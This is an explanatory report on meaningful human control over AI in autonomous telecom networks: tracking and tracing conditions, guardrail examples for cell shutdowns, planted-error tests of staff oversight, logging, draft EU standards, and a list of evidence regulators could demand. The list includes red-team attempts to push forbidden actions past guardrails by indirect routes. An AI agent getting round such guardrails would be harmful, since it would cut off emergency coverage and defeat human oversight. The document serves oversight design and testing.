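Much of the human control in an autonomous network happens long before the decision it affects. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. Its account of control allows for such early control and sets two conditions.

The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to relevant facts about its environment. If those reasons or facts change, its behaviour should change too.

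The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anybody to act at the moment of decision. The account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which can explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash they were too drunk to avoid. The driver had control earlier, when deciding to drink.

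Suppose that in March an engineer writes a rule that cell A must never sleep, because it provides the only emergency coverage in a valley. At three o'clock one morning in September, while the engineer is in bed, an xApp proposes to put the cell to sleep and the guardrail blocks it. The cell stays on for the engineer's reason, and the engineer can explain and answer for the rule. On this account, people are in control. They would have less control if a drowsy employee had been asked to approve the shutdown and had clicked "yes" without looking at the coverage map.

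Now suppose contractors took down a neighbouring mast in June, leaving cell B as the only coverage for the upper end of the valley. The rule still protects cell A and lets cell B sleep. The engineer's reason still applies, because people in the valley must be able to call for help, but the rule no longer responds to it. Tracking failed in June, perhaps months before anyone tried to call. A rule that looked up the last remaining cell on a current coverage map would have kept cell B on.

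Tracing can also fail without anyone noticing. If the engineer left the company in May and nobody took over the rule, the log still contains a name, but nobody is responsible for the limit. Tracing also fails if a supplier's update gives the xApp a new way to cut power that the engineer never knew about. The age of a limit therefore matters less than whether somebody rechecks it when the network, the software or the staff change.

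One weakness of the account as a test for regulators is that it is unclear whose reasons the system should track. If the operator installed the rApp to save electricity, then an rApp that switches off the whole valley tracks that reason perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven refer to relevant moral reasons, but somebody has to decide which those are. In telecoms, the legal duty to protect access to emergency services partly settles this.

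Tracing is also easy to fake, because a company can write a name next to every limit, even the name of someone who had no power to change it. *Recital 73* helps correct this by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. A person who can't get a dangerous limit changed should not count as controlling it.

### How to test for compliance

Langer and colleagues compare two ways of finding out whether oversight meets the law. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the company has trained its staff, warned them about automation bias and installed a stop button. This is cheap, but it may not show whether any of these measures work. BT, for example, could truthfully have ticked a box for having a standby emergency call platform, but the platform later did not work properly when it was needed.

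The alternative to a checklist is to measure performance. Staff oversee the system for a set period, and testers count how many bad outputs the staff notice and check whether they respond correctly. This takes time and expertise in studying human behaviour, and the results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test, for example after each software update or change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. They warn that without concrete standards, a company could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

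#### Deliberate errors

AESIA proposes a way to carry out the empirical part. The provider builds a "forced error" mode into the system, which produces wrong outputs on purpose, and the company using it records whether its staff object. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live service could lead to a real one. A telecom operator could use a copy of its control centre's screens running on recorded telemetry. Staff who know they are taking a test will probably pay more attention than they would on an ordinary night, so the test is likely to overstate how often they catch errors. Planting errors on the live screens would be more realistic, but it would be safe only if software intercepted any command staff sent in response.

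The number of planted errors determines how much a test can prove. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that staff catch more than 90 per cent of dangerous proposals. If they really caught only 90 per cent, their chance of catching all of n planted errors would be

0.9ⁿ

which falls below 5 per cent at n = 29. A team that catches 29 out of 29 therefore passes. If the regulator allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors. To show a rate above 99 per cent, staff would have to catch 299 without missing any. A team of 20 could manage 29 errors easily, at one or two each, while 299 would mean about 15 each. The calculation treats all errors as equally hard to spot, so the test should include subtle ones.

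#### Records of what people could do

Logs can provide evidence about oversight while a network is in service. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) observes that many organisations can show that somebody overrode a decision, but far fewer can show what that person saw or whether intervention was still possible. In a reply, Royce Priem argues that nobody can reconstruct such facts later if the system did not record them at the time. Both posts express their writers' views, not the Commission's.

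An operator could record, with every alarm, the last moment when a response would still have prevented the harm. If the harm became irreversible at 03:01:55 and the alarm reached the screen at 03:02:10, staff could not have prevented it, and an investigator should examine the guardrail before the night shift's actions. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, expects monitoring software to collect most of this evidence. That seems right for times and measurements, but, as Mototsugu Shiraki replies, software cannot supply a person's reasons if nobody recorded them.

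#### Standards

No European standard for complying with Article 14 is finished yet. DIN published a draft of the one in preparation, Part 3 of EN 18229, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's contents list includes clauses on testing for automation bias and separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for reaching a safe state. Telecom operators have most to gain from precise wording of the safe-state requirement, because switching off a network causes harm.

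Human oversight previously belonged to Part 1 of the same standard. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian standards institute catalogue entry, lists Part 3 as a new project in March 2026. AESIA's December 2025 guideline still refers readers to Part 1, as does VDE. Even a finished standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal, according to SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Slovenian catalogue entry for the related standard on quality management.

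The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It applies to organisations of every type and extends an earlier document on keeping automated AI systems controllable. The public could comment on the draft until 16 February 2026, according to its listing at DIN. As guidance, it could help an operator design its oversight, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

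#### TM Forum's search for proof

The telecom industry has begun to ask for evidence too. Pearce reported in November 2026 that TM Forum wants to "turn trust into proof". Pearce describes the problem as how much autonomy an operator can safely give an AI agent if the operator can't prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its boundaries.

Proof of that kind would be a real advance on the autonomy scores, which measure how much the software does by itself, but it would cover only part of meaningful human control. An agent can stay within boundaries that are wrong, as happened when the guardrail protected cell A and let cell B sleep. Regulators would also need evidence about the people who set the boundaries and those who deal with the exceptions.

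### Evidence that a regulator could demand

The following list is a synthesis of the evidence and arguments above, and no law, standard or guideline prescribes it. A regulator could ask for all of it where AI can affect emergency calls, and much less where the worst result is a slow download, in keeping with the proportionality principle in Article 14.

1. **Attempts to break the limits.** The operator lists the actions that could cut off emergency calls or that nobody can undo, and an independent tester tries to get each one past the guardrails, including by indirect routes such as lowering a cell's power.
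2. **An owner for every limit.** The record gives the reason for the limit, the person who can change it, the date of the last check and the events that require a new one, such as the removal of a mast.
3. **Measured response times.** For each serious harm, the operator compares the intervention window with the time that staff needed in drills, including drills at night and with a full queue. Where staff are too slow, it identifies the automatic protection that it relies on instead.
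4. **Results of planted errors.** These cover everybody who reviews the AI's proposals, and include the errors that people missed and the good proposals that they rejected.
5. **A witnessed stop.** The operator disconnects the AI in a test area under heavy load. It shows how quickly the fallback mode takes over, which of the AI's earlier changes remain, and how long the area can carry emergency calls.
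6. **Decisions chosen by the regulator.** For a random sample, plus every case in which emergency coverage was lost, an outsider must be able to establish from the logs what the AI proposed, what the network did, what staff saw and whether they could still have intervened.
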